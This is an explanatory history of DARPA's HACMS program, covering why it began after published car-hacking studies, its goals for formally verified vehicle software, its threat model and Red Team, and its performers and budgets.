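# DARPA's HACMS program: why it was started, what it aimed to do and how it ran from 2012 to 2017

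## Why DARPA started the program

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA paid companies, universities and laboratories to write software for drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles, and to prove mathematically that whole classes of hacking attack on the software would fail.

DARPA funds high-risk research for the US military. Its programs depend heavily on their program managers, who conceive them, choose outside teams to do the work and direct those teams, all during a limited term. HACMS belonged to the Information Innovation Office, which handles DARPA's computing and software research. Its first manager was Kathleen Fisher, a specialist in programming languages. Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD* credits her with having "conceptualized, created, and executed"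 the program.

This software runs on embedded systems, which are computers built into other devices to operate them. They are found in everything from cars to microwave ovens (Koscher, *Securing Embedded Systems*, 2014). At DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day*, a briefing for prospective applicants on 21 February 2012, Fisher said that embedded systems account for 98% of all microprocessors and that 30 to 100 of them control a typical American car.

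Formal methods are techniques for stating mathematically what software must do and then proving that the code does it. A computer usually checks the proof. A test tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input, including the odd ones an attacker would pick. The program's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), warned in *The HACMS program* that a proof holds only where its assumptions hold, and that the property proved may be weaker than the one a user needs. The methods also vary widely in strength. Automatic checks built into a programming language work on any amount of code but prove little about it. An expert using an interactive proof assistant can guide the computer through a proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires, but this takes so much work that in 2017 it was still limited to programs of about 100,000 lines.

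### Breaking into a car

Two research groups supplied the program's leading example, one under Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington and one under Stefan Savage at the University of California, San Diego. The controllers in a car exchange messages over shared internal networks. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues from the two groups showed that an attacker who got into virtually any one controller could override a broad array of safety-critical systems. They got in through the diagnostic port that US law has required under the steering wheel since 1996. According to Fisher and colleagues, the researchers could then bridge all the car's networks and replace the software on every controller. An attacker who did this could control the car, because software operates the brakes, the accelerator and, in cars that park themselves,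 the steering.

The obvious reply is that somebody sitting in the driver's seat with a cable has easier ways to do harm. The researchers accepted it. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), wrote that critics had "justifiably" found the need for physical access unrealistic, and set out to settle whether an attacker could do the same from outside. They found four ways. They could infect the computer that a repair shop uses for diagnosis, which then infected any car a mechanic plugged into it. They could exploit a programming error in the Bluetooth connection for hands-free calls, or break in over the cellular link through which carmakers offer roadside assistance. And they made a digital song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player. Each route gave the same control as the cable had. (Fisher spoke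 of five routes in a 2018 interview; the managers' paper has four.)

The Bluetooth and CD attacks both relied on code that mishandled memory, which is the kind of mistake a proof can rule out. But in the repair-shop attack, the car accepted new software from a machine that there was reason to trust. A proof would help there only if somebody had first written down a rule about who may install software.

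Both studies concerned a civilian car, whose make the researchers withheld because they thought the flaws were common across the industry. Later work supported that view. In 2015, when HACMS was already under way, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it on a highway, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. In early 2012, applying the findings on cars to military vehicles was a reasonable extrapolation, given that *The Joy of Tech*, a Tufts Now profile of Fisher, describes military vehicles and drones as relying on similar technologies. Direct evidence came only from attacks that the program itself later commissioned.

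### The case against scanners and patches

At her briefing in February 2012, Fisher had to persuade applicants that ordinary computer security was inadequate for such machines. She began with three accidents: a gasoline pipeline spill in 1999 that killed three people, the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which cost $6 billion, and Chernobyl, which cost more than $300 billion. None of these was an attack, and she labelled the list as an extrapolation from safety failures. It is fair evidence of how much damage a control system can do when it fails, but not of how often anyone will try to make it fail. Fisher and colleagues later cited two better examples, a 2001 report of a hacker jailed for revenge attacks involving sewage and the researcher Jerome Radcliffe's demonstration in 2011 that he could wirelessly make his own insulin pump deliver the wrong dose.

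Engineers had until then relied on two things to protect control systems: "air gaps", meaning that no network reached the machine, and obscurity, meaning that few outsiders knew how it worked. DARPA argued that both protections were gone, and quoted Stefan Woronka of Siemens, who called the air gap a myth. Woronka ran the company's industrial security services and so had a commercial interest in the claim, but other evidence supports it. The car studies had just demonstrated several ways to break in wirelessly, and many supposedly isolated systems still take software updates from USB sticks, which can carry an infection across the gap. The briefing gave no separate evidence that obscurity had failed, though two university groups had managed to take over a production car.

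Owners of control systems were therefore borrowing virus scanners, intrusion detectors and regular patches from office computing. DARPA objected that these were poorly suited to control systems. A small controller has little computing power to spare and must respond within fixed deadlines, so a scanner could create a hazard by delaying a braking command. Cost pressure is also extreme. A patch may need lengthy checking before it can be installed, and installing it may mean recalling the product.

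This holds more for some machines than for others. One autopilot board that DARPA offered as an example platform ran at 16 megahertz with 8 kilobytes of working memory, and no commercial virus scanner would fit on it. But some controllers in cars are general-purpose processors that run Linux or Windows, and the resource argument is much weaker for those. The point about recalls was right in the Jeep case, but it depends on how carmakers delivered updates. A vehicle with a network connection could in principle receive patches over that connection.

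DARPA's next claim also applied to office computers. Scanners and patches deal with known flaws, so they can miss a "zero-day", an attack on a flaw that the defenders have not yet discovered. In its briefing, DARPA added that security tools introduce flaws of their own, stating that "1/3 of the vulnerabilities are in security software!"

The slide gives no source for the figure and does not define the set of vulnerabilities it covers. If it meant all publicly reported ones, it would be hard to believe. Fisher and colleagues cite an IBM count of roughly 8,000 for 2012, and a third of that would be more than 2,600 flaws in security products in one year. The figure would be more believable if it covered only a short list, but it would then be weaker evidence. The general claim that security software can itself be vulnerable is safer. DARPA's budget book of February 2011 had already described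 anti-virus programs as hard to maintain and "vulnerable to attack", and security software does tend to run with wide privileges. Fisher's slides for a 2025 talk, *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher 2025), list the 2024 failure in which faulty software from the security company CrowdStrike brought down computers around the world. That failure was an accident, but it also suggests that security software can put systems at risk.

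DARPA concluded from all this that it needed "a fundamentally different approach", and it had proof in mind. It relied on a remark by Felix Lindner of the security firm Recurity Labs that if software always worked as its makers intended, only a small subset of it would be open to attack. This is the weakest step in the argument. Proof removes errors of implementation, and Fisher and colleagues say explicitly that these are only one part of security. A system's security also depends on its passwords, its configuration, its hardware and the honesty of its users. The failure of patching also did not make proof the only possible remedy. DARPA was at the same time funding a program called CRASH, which took biological immune systems as its model and aimed at computers that could recover from an intrusion and differ from one another enough to frustrate a mass attack. The agency was pursuing several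 replacements for the scanner, and CRASH itself included some formal verification.

What did favor proof was the size of the target. In an interview during the program with Seffers and Ackerman, in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*, Fisher said that the operating systems of most unmanned vehicles run to thousands of lines of code, against millions for a desktop computer. (The same article gives the average car 3,200 controllers, which is probably "thirty to a hundred" misheard.)

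### Why proof looked possible

For decades, researchers had promised software without exploitable bugs but, as the program's managers concede, had not delivered it. By 2012, two results had improved the prospects, and Fisher and colleagues call them crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program.

One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges. It divides up memory, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may access. If the core is sound, a program that an attacker has taken over need not endanger the others. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research laboratory, published a proof that seL4's code matched its specification. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, a language known for memory errors, and the proof has about 480,000 lines. Designing and building the kernel took two person-years, and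 proving it correct took eleven. The team spent another nine improving its proof tools. It also kept the kernel fast. A standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on a competing unverified kernel.

The other was CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA. A compiler translates the code that people write into the instructions a processor runs, and a faulty one can put a bug into a program whose source code is correct. Leroy proved that CompCert's output behaves as the source code specifies. The code and proof came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. The programs CompCert produces run 7 to 12% slower than those produced by gcc, a common compiler, at its ordinary settings.

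The compiler took less effort to verify than the kernel because its correctness can be specified in a sentence and its separate passes can be proved one at a time, while a kernel needs a long specification. Vehicle software would include parts of both kinds. At seL4's rate, even excluding the nine person-years spent on tools, verifying 100,000 lines would take about 130 person-years. The two projects therefore showed that practical software could be proved correct, but that their methods took too much work to use on a large scale. Both teams had also developed their code and proofs together. Proving existing code correct is harder, so the software in existing vehicles would be more difficult to verify.

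Tests of CompCert had also shown the limits of what a proof covers. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs that he had found by running C compilers, including CompCert, on random programs. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that Leroy had not verified and in the hardware description that his proof assumed was correct. Testing found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler after six years of processor time. These results are strong independent evidence for the method and equally strong evidence for the managers' warning about assumptions.

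Automated software checking was also improving. Many questions about software can be reduced to satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether a formula's true-or-false variables can be set to make the whole formula true. A tool can represent each bit of the relevant memory as a variable and check whether any setting leads to a failure. If none does, the software is safe in that respect. No known method is fast on every formula, but programs called solvers do well on many that arise in practice, and an annual competition encourages developers to improve them.

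Daniel Le Berre and colleagues measured the progress by running a decade of winning solvers on the same set of problems and the same modern machine. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best at the end of the period (2010 according to the briefing, 2011 according to the 2017 paper) needed 40 seconds. The managers describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but it is a factor of 25. The gain came entirely from better solvers, and growth in processor speed and memory added to it. People had built the seL4 and CompCert proofs with interactive assistants, so faster solvers were only indirectly relevant to them. The solvers mattered more as a reason to hope that the next proofs would need less human labor.

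Fisher and colleagues add that by then many proof tools once used only by their inventors had become usable by others. DARPA made a related point in 2012 by quoting Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, who noted that two large verification projects had been able to share much of their tooling. The managers' remaining reason is that critical systems had grown too complex for testing alone. They base this on Amazon engineers' experience, published in 2014, two years after the program began, so this reason cannot have influenced the decision to start it, at least in that form.

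### From smartphones to vehicles

Fisher joined Tufts University in 2011 after 15 years at AT&T's research laboratory, and left for DARPA almost at once. In an interview with Iskander (2018), *Professor Kathleen Fisher*, she recalled arriving with seL4 and the verified compiler already in mind. She had the idea of applying their methods to operating systems to remove the easy flaws that hackers like best. She learned of the car studies only after she got to DARPA, and then saw vehicles as "even more compelling than a cell phone platform" for using the tools. She extended the idea to robots, medical devices and prison doors.

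DARPA's budget papers help explain the mention of cell phones. The HACMS entry in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (February 2012) is marked "Formerly Assured Mobile Platform". A year earlier, DARPA had proposed the Assured Mobile Platform as a new program to secure smartphones and personal digital assistants. The program was to use electronically steerable antennas and "security reach-back", in which a phone would draw on security resources in the cloud. The 2011 entry did not mention vehicles or proof.

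By February 2012 DARPA had dropped most of that plan, including the antennas and the cloud, but it still faced the problem of processors too small to do much security work. Military vehicles and weapon systems now headed the list of devices, with smartphones further down. DARPA now hoped that researchers could soon prove an entire embedded operating system correct "at reasonable costs". Proof would also help with the small processors, because software checked in advance can skip many of the checks that would otherwise slow it down while it runs.

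The change fits Fisher's account well, but she gave that account six years later, and the budget entries don't name anyone. The entries do show that others at DARPA were also concerned about vehicles. The February 2011 budget book included a program called Resilient Networks, which covered the control systems of vehicles and weapons and new ways to verify them. A year later, DARPA had renamed it Resilient Clouds and dropped vehicles from its description. There is no record of whether anyone deliberately moved that part of the work to HACMS. Fisher can most plausibly claim the idea of applying the seL4 and CompCert methods to the machines that Kohno and Savage had shown were open to attack.

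In its 2012 budget book, DARPA also proposed a similar program, Cyber Physical Assurance and Resiliency (CYPHAR), to start in fiscal year 2013. Its premise was nearly the same as that of HACMS, that designers of computer-controlled machines had considered safety and performance but paid almost no attention to malicious attacks. Its methods were different: measures of resilience, secure sensors and encryption devices for combat systems, and algorithms to work out from sensor readings how to detect an attack. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), published that April, still lists HACMS in the same part of the budget but not CYPHAR. DARPA gave no reason, and it is not known whether the agency cancelled CYPHAR, renamed it or moved it elsewhere.

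## What the program promised to build

Two days after the briefing, on 23 February 2012, DARPA published the program's goal in its call for proposals, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). DARPA asked for technology to build "high-assurance" machines controlled by software, and defined high assurance as "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties".

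The definition has three requirements, and software can meet one while failing another. Functional correctness means that a program does what its specification describes. An autopilot specified to carry out every command it receives can be functionally correct and still carry out a hijacker's commands. Safety means preventing harm, whatever the cause. For example, a robot must stop before it hits an obstacle. Security means withstanding an adversary, so a drone must ignore commands from strangers. A drone that accepts commands only from its owner is secure in this respect, but it is still unsafe if the owner can fly it into a hill.

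In that last case, the program's air team treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. Nobody could have deduced that choice from the code. Somebody has to write a separate specification for each demand, and the word "appropriate" left open which safety and security properties to include. For its requirements, the air team drew on public lists of known attacks and common software weaknesses. These requirements included that the aircraft execute only well-formed commands from its ground station and that it switch to a preset behavior if the radio link failed.

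### The synthesizer

DARPA wanted a tool, which it called a synthesizer, that would turn such specifications into code and a proof at the same time. At the February briefing, DARPA showed what engineers would feed into it:

- a functional specification, stating what the program must do;
- a safety policy and a security policy;
- resource constraints, such as limits on memory or running time;
- a description of the hardware;
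- a description of the environment in which the machine would operate.

The synthesizer would also draw on libraries of verified code. It would produce the program, the proof and diagnostic information, which was presumably meant to help engineers when no program could meet all their requirements.

The proof would establish that the program implements its functional specification, satisfies both policies and stays within its resource constraints, provided that the hardware and environment match their descriptions. DARPA wanted the proof to cover the executable, the instructions that the processor runs, so that a compiler could not introduce an undetected bug after the proof was finished. It also wanted a proof that a computer could check. Users would then not have to trust the synthesizer, because a separate checker would reject the proof if the code was wrong.

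DARPA cited Paraglide, a research tool at IBM, as its precedent. Programmers had spent two years producing about 50 buggy versions of a work queue, a data structure that lets many processes share a list of tasks. Paraglide generated a correct one. It proposed a piece of code and checked it against the specification and a description of the hardware. If the check failed, it used the reason to propose another version. Such code is notoriously difficult to write, but the function DARPA displayed was only about a dozen lines long, far shorter than an autopilot.

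DARPA asked only for "semi-automated" synthesis. Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman that the program was also developing domain-specific languages (programming languages restricted to one narrow kind of task) and using automated theorem provers on code as developers wrote it. All of this work was for new software, and Fisher said, "We've given up trying to verify legacy code."

### Proofs that combine

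Engineers could not realistically prove a whole vehicle correct in one piece. In *HACMS*, a conference keynote abstract, Fisher (2012) called making proofs composable a key technical challenge, so that engineers could build a high-assurance system from high-assurance components. Otherwise, they would have to redo the entire proof whenever they joined two parts.

Components that have each been proven correct can still fail when combined. Suppose engineers prove that a braking controller stops a robot in time if it receives a distance reading every tenth of a second. They also prove that the sensor software reports distances accurately, but prove nothing about when it reports them. Both proofs are valid, but the robot can still hit the wall if the readings arrive too late. DARPA's briefing listed this kind of mismatch, between components with "different notions of time", among the main technical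 problems.

The air team addressed this by giving each part a contract that lists what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Cofer and colleagues describe a tool called AGREE, which checks whether the contract of the whole follows from the contracts of its parts. For the robot, the proof would fail and AGREE would produce a counterexample in which the reading comes too late. Engineers can repeat this check at each level, from small components up to the aircraft.

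The contracts at the lowest level must be checked by other methods. Cofer and colleagues mention model checking, which exhaustively searches a program's possible states, and ordinary testing. A proof about the whole aircraft could therefore rest partly on components that engineers had only tested. The proof also required that components affect one another only through the connections in the design, so the team needed a verified kernel such as seL4 to keep them apart.

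### Tools, components and vehicles

On its *HACMS* program page, DARPA promised a set of publicly available tools, integrated into a workbench for commercial and military developers. It intended to use the tools to generate open-source components for operating systems and control systems, and to build military vehicles from those components.

The workbench was to resemble Eclipse, a popular application in which programmers write and test code, and would let vehicle engineers use every tool from one place. DARPA warned applicants that this was a large research effort and "not simply an engineering task", because tools from different laboratories would need either a common way to represent programs or translators between their different representations.

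For the vehicles, DARPA planned to move from a single component to a complete system. But it told applicants that a high-assurance version of a key part of a complex vehicle would be more persuasive than a complete high-assurance version of a simple one.

### The assumed attacker

Fisher and colleagues write that HACMS assumed attackers had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the design process, the architecture and all the source code. This demanding assumption fitted DARPA's view that keeping a system's details secret no longer protected it. To limit its scope, the program also assumed that the hardware was correct.

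The managers excluded physical attacks because one remote attacker could strike many vehicles at once over a wide area, while physical attacks on the same scale would take far more people and money. This is a good argument for cars but a less convincing one for military equipment, since an enemy might be willing to spend a great deal to sabotage one aircraft.

In 2012 DARPA also told applicants that the Red Team, the hired penetration testers, would succeed if it injected its own code, forced sensors to deliver false values or prevented users from achieving their mission. If the vehicle's outer defenses failed, the team could communicate directly with its control systems.

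These criteria include much that proofs about software cannot rule out. A receiver with flawless software may still compute the wrong position from false GPS signals, and jamming the radio may end the mission without touching the software. Cofer and colleagues accepted that they could not keep attackers off the airwaves, so their requirement that the aircraft execute authorized commands promptly applied only when nobody was jamming or flooding the link. In *The Fracture Project* (2017), its final report as leader of the Red Team, Draper Laboratory wrote that an early decision put many aspects of communications security out of scope, and that the finished vehicles had communications vulnerabilities as a result.

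### Four attacks on one drone

Suppose a drone has the full proof that DARPA wanted, and that its security policy accepts commands only from users with the right password.

An attacker might send the drone a malformed message that is longer than the buffer, the area of memory reserved for it. In ordinary C code, the excess can overwrite neighboring memory and let the attacker run their own instructions. Researchers used a flaw of this kind to break into a car through its Bluetooth connection. The proof that the drone's software implements its specification rules out this attack, because running the attacker's instructions would violate the specification.

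The proof does not rule out an attack in which a thief steals the operator's password and sends a well-formed command to land in a field, because software that obeys the command is meeting its specification. Cofer and colleagues concede that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" once an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity. A safety policy could limit the damage, for example by confining the drone to a certain area, but only if it applied to authorized users too.

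The next attacker exploits a flaw in the drone's processor. The proof doesn't cover this attack because its first condition is that the processor behaves as described.

DARPA's threat model excluded a technician with a cable, but the proof may still give some protection against one. If the technician sends bad data through a port that verified code controls, that code should handle it as safely as a bad radio message, but the proof doesn't cover any software the technician installs in its place. Physical and remote attacks can also overlap, because the researchers who infected a repair shop's computer needed only an unsuspecting mechanic to connect it to a car. The air team later went beyond the original threat model and showed that its software on Boeing's helicopter could contain an attack from a compromised USB maintenance device.

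### When the assumptions are wrong

Three of these attacks exploit an assumption of the proof, so one can object that proof only moves the weak point from the code to the assumptions. Fisher and colleagues count this among the obstacles to wider use of formal methods, citing the bugs that random testing found in CompCert.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues ran each random program through several compilers and suspected any compiler whose result differed from the rest. Six bugs in the unverified front end made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One affected a program that checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled program returned no. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one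 instruction. These did less harm because the assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the oversized numbers.

The managers reply that the same tests exposed bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's verified part, and that CompCert's developers have since fixed and verified its front end. Later evidence supports the managers. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs discovered up to then and found none in the verified parts, so the proof had at least narrowed down where developers needed to look. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions, and Monniaux and Boulmé thought systematic testing could deal with them.

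I'd expect this reply to carry less weight for vehicles.

A compiler depends mostly on assumptions about programming languages and processors, which are documented in manuals, while a vehicle also depends on assumptions about brakes, terrain and weather. Draper Laboratory found a way to make one of the program's ground vehicles crash into obstacles because the vehicle's designers had modeled its deceleration poorly.

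Carnegie Mellon University, one of the performers, developed a partial remedy, described in *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017). The university's tools generate a monitor that checks, while the vehicle is running, whether the controller and its surroundings still fit the model used in the proof. If they do not, the vehicle enters a failsafe mode. The monitor depends on sensors, so the team added statistical tests that compare the sensors' readings, for instance by checking a GPS position against the distance measured at the wheels.

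### What the teams delivered

The same Carnegie Mellon tools came closest to the promised synthesizer. An engineer first proves that a mathematical model of the controller is safe. From that model, the tools derive the condition the monitor checks, along with a proof that the condition is correct. They then rewrite the condition step by step into efficient code, preserving its mathematical meaning and extending the proof at each step. Carnegie Mellon deployed the technology on a ground robot, an American car, a quadcopter, Boeing's helicopter and a self-driving truck, and two other performers, Boeing and HRL, used the tools themselves. But the monitors did a narrow job, such as checking that the nearest obstacle was farther away than the vehicle's maximum stopping distance, and were not whole autopilots or operating systems.

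The air team relied more on a safer language. The software company Galois created Ivory, a language that generates C code but has no pointer arithmetic, null pointers or variable-length arrays, all common sources of memory errors. The team used it to rewrite all the flight control functions of its research quadcopter and critical control and communication functions of Boeing's helicopter. Another tool generated the code that connected the components directly from the model of the system's architecture. This was a form of synthesis, but most of the tool was itself unverified.

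Fisher and colleagues put the quadcopter's high-assurance code at about 80,000 lines after the first phase, but neither they nor Cofer and colleagues say how much of it came from specifications and how much from programs people wrote in Ivory. Fisher and colleagues probably use "high assurance" more loosely than DARPA had in 2012. Ivory rules out memory errors, but it does not by itself prove that a flight controller flies the aircraft correctly.

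DARPA did get open-source components when the air team published its models, software and tools, including the quadcopter's code. Work on the single public workbench at least began, since Carnegie Mellon built plug-ins for it, but the university released its own tools separately, as an installable package and a cloud service. The air team's tools shared a different environment, based on a language for describing system architecture. It is unclear from the surviving accounts whether anyone combined the two sets in one finished product. Cofer (2022) describes later work, in a program called CASE, on an integrated design environment and on synthesizing components from formal specifications. Both had been goals of HACMS, so researchers evidently still saw room for improvement.

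## How the teams were chosen and paid

DARPA recruited teams through a broad agency announcement, a public call for research proposals that states a goal and lets applicants choose the method. The notice, DARPA-BAA-12-21, lists a posting date of 23 February 2012 and a single response date of 10 July, so applicants appear to have had four and a half months to respond.

In practice applicants had less than seven weeks to submit proposals. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA releases formal solicitation for HACMS cyber security initiative for military vetronics* (2012) gives 10 April as the deadline for initial responses and 10 July for final ones. But at the briefing on 21 February, Mark Jones, who presented DARPA's contracting rules, explained that the initial closing date "is THE timeframe to submit proposals". The date of one award supports this. The Kestrel Institute, a research laboratory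 in Palo Alto, received its contract on 31 July, according to SAM Daily's *Specware Synthesis Technology* (2012). DARPA could hardly have completed expert review and contract negotiations in the three weeks after 10 July, but it could plausibly have done so in the sixteen weeks after 10 April.

Applicants had only seven weeks to find partners and price several years of research, and each subcontractor needed its own cost proposal. The schedule probably favored groups that already had working tools and knew one another. Applicants had a little warning. On 8 February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to brief industry Feb. 21 on vetronics embedded computing cyber security* (2012) reported the coming briefing, which was unclassified and voluntary.

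### Five kinds of work

DARPA divided the program into five technical areas and told applicants what each would owe the others.

The military vehicle experts (area 1) would choose suitable defense vehicles and teach the other researchers what made them hard to secure. They also had to write "challenge problems", unclassified exercises that posed some of the same difficulties, and later apply the research results to the real vehicles. They were to give the Red Team working, unmodified vehicles by the third month.

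Area 2 covered research on proof and synthesis for operating system components, and Area 3 covered the same for control systems. Researchers in both areas had to demonstrate their tools on the challenge problems and on at least one open platform. DARPA's examples of open platforms were the LandShark, a ground robot made by Black-I Robotics, and two small hobby aircraft. The researchers also had to advise the vehicle experts and hand their tools to the integrators. No group had to solve every research problem DARPA had listed.

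Integration (area 4) consisted of the shared workbench and the assembly of verified components into high-assurance versions of the challenge problems and open vehicles.

The Red Team (area 5), which DARPA called the "Voice of the Offense", would attack the vehicles before and after the researchers rebuilt them. It was also to work with the other performers throughout, so that they would learn of possible flaws early. The other performers had to give it a working high-assurance vehicle one month before the end of each phase, and it had to give DARPA a security assessment by the end of that month. A month is a short time to attack an unfamiliar system, and a real enemy could study one for years. The team's early work on the original vehicles helped, but the rebuilt vehicles had new software.

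Applicants for the vehicle, integration and Red Team areas had to state what level of classified work they could support. Areas 2 and 3 had no clearance requirement. DARPA expected to keep most of the program unclassified, but warned that vulnerabilities, capabilities, testing and countermeasures might be classified. It strongly discouraged applicants from offering vehicles classified above Secret. Not everyone on a cleared team needed a clearance, as long as the lead contractor kept uncleared staff away from classified data.

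This arrangement let DARPA use people and organizations that a fully classified program would have excluded, including many university researchers and foreign laboratories. It mattered for NICTA, the Australian laboratory behind seL4, although foreign participants still had to comply with export controls. But a researcher without a clearance might prove something useful about an exercise or a hobby drone and never see the feature of the military vehicle that would defeat the method. DARPA relied on the vehicle experts to prevent this, so a poorly chosen challenge problem could misdirect work in the other areas.

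### Cooperation instead of competition

DARPA did not give applicants a common statement of work. Panels of experts were to judge each proposal on its own merit and its relevance to the research goals "rather than against each other". The panels could include hired advisers bound by nondisclosure agreements. DARPA could accept all, some or none of the proposals, and could fund only part of one. It reserved no money for small businesses or for any category of university.

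The rule against comparing proposals can't have been absolute, since a fixed budget forces an agency to choose some good proposals over others. But it meant DARPA could fund both a compiler specialist and a robotics group without judging their proposals as competing answers to the same question.

Applicants also had to list any software for which the government would receive less than unlimited rights, and justify the restriction. DARPA wanted at least "Government Purpose Rights", which broadly let the government use and share the material for its own work. Those rights alone would not have given the public the open tools promised under the program, so DARPA asked applicants with proprietary software to explain how DARPA could still reach its goals, including transferring results to users.

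DARPA planned to group the performers it selected for the first four areas into one or more design teams, each of which would produce a high-assurance vehicle. A performer could belong to more than one team. The teams would not compete, and DARPA expected no "down-selection", the practice of dropping some contestants between phases.

HACMS needed laboratories to share their tools and vehicle makers to help the Red Team. A laboratory has little incentive to share if it expects to lose its funding to a rival, and a vehicle maker has little incentive to help if it expects to lose its funding over a bad security report. Proofs also take a long time, as seL4 had shown, and a team eliminated after eighteen months might have left only half a proof, which is of little use.

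But a weak approach could also last longer than it should. Because the teams would work on different vehicles with different tools, nobody could cleanly compare how much security each method provided for the money. The teams also depended on one another, so if the operating system researchers were late, the integrators would be late too, and the Red Team might lose part of its month.

Close cooperation might also have made the Red Team too gentle. The weaknesses that Draper Laboratory reported in its final account suggest otherwise.

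DARPA kept some control by committing money in installments, as agencies commonly do with research contracts. Kestrel's award was worth $3,975,543, but DARPA's list of contract funding for fiscal year 2012 shows only $359,034 for it, about 9% of the total. "No anticipated down-selection" was a statement of intent, so DARPA could still have withheld later installments from a performer that did badly.

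### Who was chosen

The air team consisted of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the Australian research organization NICTA (later part of Data61) and the University of Minnesota. Their work closely matched the technical areas. Boeing supplied the helicopter and knowledge of how it worked, NICTA supplied the verified kernel, and Galois supplied the language for the flight control software. Rockwell Collins and Minnesota worked on the architecture models and the analysis that joined the parts.

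Rockwell Collins is the only one of these five that appears under HACMS in DARPA's list of contract funding for fiscal year 2015. The other four were therefore probably subcontractors paid out of its agreement, and the value of their shares is not public. If so, Rockwell Collins had largely assembled the air team itself, rather than DARPA forming it from separate winners.

The table shows the research performers on the 2015 list. The yearly sums are obligations (money the government has legally committed), not the full value of the awards.

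| Performer | Full award | Obligated in fiscal 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins | not public | $4,993,631 |
| SRI International | not public | $3,467,838 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | not public | $1,593,415 |
| Princeton University | not public | $1,562,192 |
| HRL Laboratories | $2,832,108 (August 2012) | $1,462,236 |
| Draper Laboratory | not public | $912,625 |
| Kestrel Institute | $3,975,543 (July 2012) | $900,650 |
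| University of Pennsylvania | not public | $879,232 |
| Purdue University | not public | $249,996 |
| New York University | not public | $191,519 |
| BAE Systems | not public | $58,235 |

HRL, a research laboratory in Malibu, California, received its award on 13 August 2012 for work on "advanced compositional modeling of software", according to SAM Daily's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems Through Advanced Compositional Modeling of Software (HACMS-TACMS)* (2012). DARPA obligated more than half as much again for HRL in 2015 alone. The published award may have covered only the early part of the work, so it is not a reliable figure for HRL's total.

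The award notices and funding lists don't name technical areas, so assigning the remaining performers to them takes some guesswork. Draper led the Red Team. No separate entries identify its partners on that team, so Draper may have paid them as subcontractors. Carnegie Mellon worked on control monitors, which places it in area 3. Kestrel's contract, "Specware Synthesis Technology", was clearly for synthesis, but the title doesn't show whether the target was operating systems or control software. SRI, a large research institute in California, received more than anyone except Rockwell Collins. That would fit an integrating role on the ground side, but the size of a payment is weak evidence of what it was for.

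DARPA paid all eleven through the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, which acted as its contracting agent. DARPA had ruled out grants. Under the Defense Department's usual numbering convention, the award numbers indicate that the five universities had cooperative agreements, in which the government takes a substantial part in the work, and that most of the others had ordinary procurement contracts. Rockwell Collins had an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from many federal purchasing rules.

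Eight of the award numbers are from fiscal year 2012, which ended on 30 September 2012. The numbers for BAE, New York University and Purdue are consecutive and from fiscal 2013, so DARPA probably added the three together, after the main selection. These three had the smallest sums in 2015.

The 2015 entries, including $260,149 for Schafer Corporation, total about $16.5 million. Rockwell Collins and SRI received just over half of that, and Draper less than 6%. Draper's share seems small given that it led the only group whose job was to prove the others wrong, but attacking a vehicle generally takes fewer people than rebuilding its software.

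Schafer appears on the same list under many unrelated DARPA programs, which suggests that it provided advice or administration rather than research. The same is true of Booz Allen Hamilton ($326,012) and CACI ($67,754) in 2012. The largest HACMS entry for that year is $528,000 for Black-I Robotics. The company had demonstrated its robot at the February briefing, and the payment may well have been for LandSharks. The only HACMS entries for 2012 are for these three companies and Kestrel. HRL is missing despite its August award, so the list is either incomplete or leaves out awards for which DARPA committed the money later.

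### The budget

Every year DARPA sends Congress a budget book that requests money for the coming fiscal year and updates the figures for earlier ones. The table shows the requested and updated amounts for HACMS, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Book with the request | Later figure | Book with the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | 8.250 | February 2012 |
| 2013 | 17.000 | February 2012 | 16.064 | March 2014 at the latest |
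| 2014 | 23.117 | April 2013 | 23.889 | February 2015 at the latest |
| 2015 | 29.000 | March 2014 | 24.000 | February 2015 |
| 2016 | 34.500 | February 2015 | – | – |

DARPA requested money for 2012 under the program's earlier name, Assured Mobile Platform. The 2012 figure for HACMS comes not from that request but from the February 2012 budget book, issued when the year was already under way.

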